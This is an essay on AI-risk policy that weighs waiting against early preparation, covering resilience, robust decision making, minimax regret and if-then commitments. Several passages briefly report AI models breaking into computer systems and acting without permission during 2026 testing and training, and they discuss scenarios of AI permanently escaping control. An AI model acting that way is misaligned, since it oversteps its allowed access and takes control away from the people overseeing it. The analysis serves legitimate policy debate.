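Governments and companies can prepare for AI's effects without foreseeing them. They could train more safety researchers, stockpile masks against an engineered virus, or agree on what would make them stop development. Robin Hanson opposes a pause, but he thinks most work on AI's dangers should wait.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, Hanson argues that if people save their money now, they will have more to spend on the problem later, when they know more about AI. He compares early safety work to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. He thinks it makes sense to build up a field of experts only shortly before the world needs them.

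In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (Overcoming Bias, 2022), Robin Hanson argued that money invested now would pay for far more analysis later. At a return of 5 per cent a year, $1 million grows to about $11.5 million in 50 years but only to about $1.3 million in five, so the argument is much stronger if the problems are far away. In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century off. If Daniel Kokotajlo is right that companies could automate AI research by the end of 2028, a fund started today would hardly have grown before it was needed.

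Hanson expects people to handle most problems as they appear. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to where passengers were waiting, for example, the firm would soon notice and replace it. He accepts that an AI running a company or army could do substantial damage before its owners cut off its supplies. But he says that owners already know how to deal with managers who stop obeying them, and that liability insurance could compensate bystanders. Insurance can cover accidents such as car crashes, but no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed most of its customers.

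All this depends on AI improving gradually. Hanson argues that single inventions often come in jumps, but the jumps average out across a field as wide as energy or transport. The best locomotives, for example, improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. He concedes that people would have to prepare early if AI might appear suddenly, fully formed and beyond anyone's influence. If such an event were equally likely in any year and the average wait were 200 years, there would be a 0.5 per cent chance next year and nearly a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. He thinks this scenario is possible but less likely than many people believe.

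Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject waiting in *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A chimpanzee's brain is much like a human brain but about a quarter of the size. Nobody could have told from comparing the two brains that only one species would walk on the moon. AI might cross a similar threshold inside a laboratory, perhaps when it becomes able to do all AI research, and people might find out only afterwards.

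Their comparison shows that gradual changes in a brain can have sudden effects. But nobody tested our ancestors every few months, as developers test their models. The break-ins of 2026 were also the kind of warning Hanson expected, since the models caused real trouble while people could still shut them down. By his standard, it is no longer too early to work on containing AI agents. The most dangerous abilities may not appear first in a mild form, though, and if they don't, people who wait to see them will start preparing too late.

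Even someone who wants to prepare early may not know what to do. *Technological revolutions: Ethics and policy in the dark* (Bostrom, 2007) discusses why a technological revolution is hard to judge near its start. Its long-term effects are unpredictable, and it isn't obvious how much anyone's choices bring it about. It may also change culture, and perhaps human nature, so the people who live with the result may not share the values of those who chose it.

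*Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006) suggests asking how our present methods of assessing technology would have performed in earlier revolutions. Someone advising the first farmers, about 11,000 years ago, might have promised them more food. The population grew rapidly, but nutrition and quality of life declined, at least initially. An ethics committee assessing the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 would hardly have foreseen that the United States would respond by creating a defence research agency whose communication network would later become the internet.

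The essay recommends modesty about long-term predictions and more attention to the institutions that gather information and make decisions. For example, a statistics office that could measure hiring every month would help a government respond to the AI office system whether clerks' wages rose or fell.

### Anticipation and resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a more general case for preparing without a forecast. He distinguished anticipation from resilience. A government that relies on anticipation tries to predict dangers and prevent them, for instance by banning a drug. Resilience is the ability to cope with unexpected dangers after they appear. A country with an inventive drug industry is resilient because its companies can develop treatments for diseases that nobody foresaw.

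Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy, because people are often wrong about what is coming. In the chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, he says anticipation is better only if people know what the danger is, when it will come, how to prevent it and how much prevention is enough, and then do what is needed.

*Trial Without Error*, a letter written a few days after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, defended learning from mistakes. It argued that people who may not act until they know the outcome can't do anything new. It also argued that guarding against every conceivable harm uses up money and skill that people would need when something surprised them.

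Wildavsky wanted to guard in advance against only the most likely or most dangerous harms and deal with the rest as they came. He also wanted variety, so he would have limited nuclear power if it had seemed about to dominate the energy industry. A hospital could apply the same idea to AI by using two suppliers and making sure its staff can still work without either.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend resilience. They take their definition of it from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who thought a new technology's risks were too hard to establish before people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can make a well-founded estimate of the probability of AI catastrophes, because there is no record of similar events and no precise model to calculate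 from.

"No regret" policies are ones that would help whatever AI turns out to be. Governments could protect whistleblowers, require companies to report harmful incidents, fund research on risks and build early warning systems. They could also encourage software developers to use AI to find security flaws before attackers do. People who fear extinction and people who expect only faster office software could agree on all of these policies.

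Other policies would help in one future and harm in another. If AI remains an ordinary technology, releasing powerful models openly would spread the means of defence and prevent a few companies from holding all the power. If superintelligence is possible, open release would make it harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few actors, because the knowledge is already widespread and a failure by one of those few could affect everyone. They would cautiously encourage openness for now and be ready to change course. But a government that changed course could only stop future releases, because it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

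How well resilience works depends on what is left after the damage. Suppose criminals use AI to shut down a country's payment system. If shops can take cash and banks have good backups, the disruption might last two days instead of two months, and the banks could then repair the flaw. An engineered virus that killed 1 per cent of humanity would kill more than 80 million people. That would be terrible, but the survivors could still develop vaccines and make the next attack harder.

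Other harms would leave nobody able to repair them. If a dictator had an army of loyal machines, most people might survive but never be able to remove him. If everyone died, nobody would be left to recover. In his 1979 letter, Wildavsky compared refusing risk to a parody of a gangster film in which someone tells Louie that "your first mistake will be your last", but that warning might be accurate for a superintelligence.

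Wildavsky's conditions for relying on anticipation don't hold for superintelligence either, since nobody knows when it would become dangerous or how much prevention would be enough. His exception for the most dangerous harms gives better guidance, but someone still has to decide which harms qualify. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI speculative, meaning the true risk may be zero and research might show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled the question. That is a good reason to pay for research, but a space agency that needed years to build a deflecting rocket might have had to start before the measurements were made.

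Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to catch dangerous systems early. In their example, a robot sent to get paper clips as quickly as possible steals them, and its makers shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. The pauses and repairs of 2026 partly support this. But Anthropic's tests before release had missed the problem, so passing early tests is weaker evidence than their argument requires.

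### Finding a policy that works in many futures

Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), advise planners to stop asking what the long-term future will bring and ask which actions today will serve their long-term interests. Their method, robust decision making, has four steps:

1. The people making the decision agree on their goals, the policies they could adopt and what they don't know.
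2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time, to see how each policy performs.
3. They look for the conditions under which a policy fails.
4. They compare the policies and improve the weak ones, then run the model again until the decision-makers settle on a policy that does well enough across many futures.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how a water agency in southern California used the method. The agency's 25-year plan, drawn up in 2005, ignored climate change. Analysts from RAND, an American research organisation, tested the plan under 200 sets of assumptions and counted it as a failure whenever costs exceeded the original estimate by at least 20 per cent. It failed in about 120 cases.

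The analysts found that these failures mostly required three things to happen together: rainfall dropped by at least 10 per cent, less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. Failures fell to about 30 if the agency kept the same plan but checked every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and acted when the gap passed a set limit. The agency adopted a version with some extra early investment, which failed in 25 cases. People who doubted climate change could support it too, because they didn't have to agree on a forecast.

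The method can also handle political uncertainty. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Official analysts had assumed that a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack, and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. When RAND varied that compensation from nothing to the full loss, it found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money across a very wide range of assumptions.

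The water agency had a model that connected rainfall to water supply. Nobody has a comparable model that connects AI to wages or human survival, so anyone who applies the method to AI has to rely much more on judgement. A small example of how that might work uses minimax regret, a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. A policy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best available policy would have done. The rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret across the possible futures is smallest.

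Each cell in the table below gives an invented value for the result, followed by the regret in brackets.

| Policy | AI improves slowly and safely | AI does serious but repairable damage | AI could permanently escape control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead at full speed | 100 (0) | 20 (40) | −200 (200) | 200 |
| Go ahead with safeguards | 85 (15) | 60 (0) | −80 (80) | 80 |
| Halt | 0 (100) | 0 (60) | 0 (0) | 100 |

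Minimax regret favours going ahead with safeguards, because that option has the smallest maximum regret. Applying the rule doesn't require estimating how likely each future is. Stephen Gardiner's rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case would favour the halt, because its worst result is 0. Minimax regret also counts what people would lose by halting if AI turned out to be safe.

The result depends heavily on how well the safeguards work. If going ahead with safeguards were worth −120 in the most dangerous future instead of −80, that policy's largest regret would be 120 and the rule would favour a halt. The result depends just as much on which futures are included. Adding a future in which a halt led to war, with a value of −300 for the halt and 0 for the other two policies, would make the rule favour safeguards again. Because the rule ignores probability, even a very unlikely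 future can decide the result once it is in the table.

A stranger fault of minimax regret is that adding a policy nobody would choose can change which of the others it favours. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme of defences against AI, worth −20, 0 and 50 in the three futures. Its largest regret is 120. Because it does so well in the dangerous future, the safeguards' regret there rises to 130, while the halt's largest regret stays at 100. The rule now favours the halt, although neither the halt nor the safeguards have changed.

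People can use a table like this to see what they would have to believe to prefer one policy over another, but it can't replace an argument about which futures are plausible. Here, two people who disagree about superintelligence would find that much of their disagreement is about whether safeguards would work, which researchers can at least partly test.

### What later AI could do for us

Some preparation may be unnecessary because AI will soon do it better. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider the argument that alignment is the only thing worth working on now. According to this argument, a misaligned superintelligence will take over whatever else people have prepared, and an aligned one can be asked to solve their other problems.

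MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with this for some problems but not for many others:

| Task | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs without AI | Largely, if AI speeds up drug discovery soon | Later discoveries would swamp the early work |
| Planning for advanced nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably come late, though a few experts would be useful now |
| Stopping a small group from seizing power | No | The group might succeed with AI weaker than superintelligence, and then control the superintelligence too |
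| Rules on autonomous weapons and on space | No | Governments are setting precedents now that could last for decades |
| Creating institutions and training officials | No | Both take years, even with AI's help |
| Agreements to share power | No | The winner of a race will have little reason to sign one |

The last row depends on people not yet knowing who will win. Suppose the United States and China each fear losing a race to superintelligence. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's resources to a 20 per cent chance of controlling all of them, so both could gain from promising in advance to share. Once one of them had won, it would gain nothing from such a promise. It might also break a promise it had already made, so the agreement would need enforcement that still worked against a country with a superintelligence.

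Early work can also make AI useful for a problem sooner. Researchers could collect the data needed to train an AI for a particular task, and governments could change purchasing rules that would stop officials from using it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even a few months could matter during a period of very fast progress. They would also postpone some decisions. Countries might agree that nobody will send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, so that people can use better AI to think about how to govern space.

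Leaving work for AI to do later is risky if the AI arrives late or never becomes trustworthy. A government that stopped funding ordinary drug research in 2026, expecting AI to take over within two years, would lose 20 years of treatments if the AI took until 2046. Training officials is safer because it costs little and would be useful even if AI improved slowly.

### Commitments with a trigger

Some precautions are too expensive to take before anyone knows whether they are needed. In the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called this an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on weak evidence may adopt unnecessary or ineffective measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, a new ability may appear too suddenly for society to protect itself. The dilemma resembles David Collingridge's, but he worried about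 a technology becoming entrenched, while Bengio and his colleagues worried about it improving too quickly.

One response is to decide now what to do if certain evidence appears. Holden Karnofsky called such promises "if-then commitments" in 2024. A developer names a dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through building a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has the ability, the developer must have particular protections in place, such as security strong enough to stop thieves from copying the model, or delay until they are ready. People who disagree about when the ability will arrive, or whether it ever will, can still agree on the commitment, because it requires little until then.

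At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set thresholds of this kind. A year later, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with biological and similar weapons, though it had not established that it had. Acting on that doubt was sensible, because a company that waited for proof would face the evidence dilemma again.

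In 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model, citing the model's cyber capabilities, so an observed capability affected what a company did. But in February of that year, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and nobody could hold the company to it because the promise was voluntary.

Companies also reacted more to what their models had done than to what tests suggested they could do. Three of the year's four pauses followed actions that models had taken without permission, many of them during testing or training. A commitment that requires protections only by the time of release would not have prevented those.

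A trigger therefore has to go off well before the danger arrives. Suppose models become dangerous once they can complete tasks that take a person 64 hours, and the length of the tasks they can complete doubles every six months. If the protections take a year to install, the developer must start when models reach 16 hours. If it tests models only every six months, a model might pass 16 hours just after one test and be close to 32 by the next, so the developer should start at 8. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that nobody knows whether the danger begins at 64 hours. A developer can allow for that with a wider margin, but the wider the margin, the sooner it must spend money on protections and the harder the commitment is to keep.

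Governments could put triggers into law, so that a company couldn't drop them on its own. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's proposal for capability thresholds would be a step in that direction, though a model's break-in to a computer system would not trigger a threshold based on how well the model predicts text. A law could also require a company to stop work on any model that enters a computer system without permission, until outside inspectors have found out why. Officials could apply that rule without a forecast or an agreed measure of intelligence. The rule would protect people only if they could detect and survive a model's first break-in.
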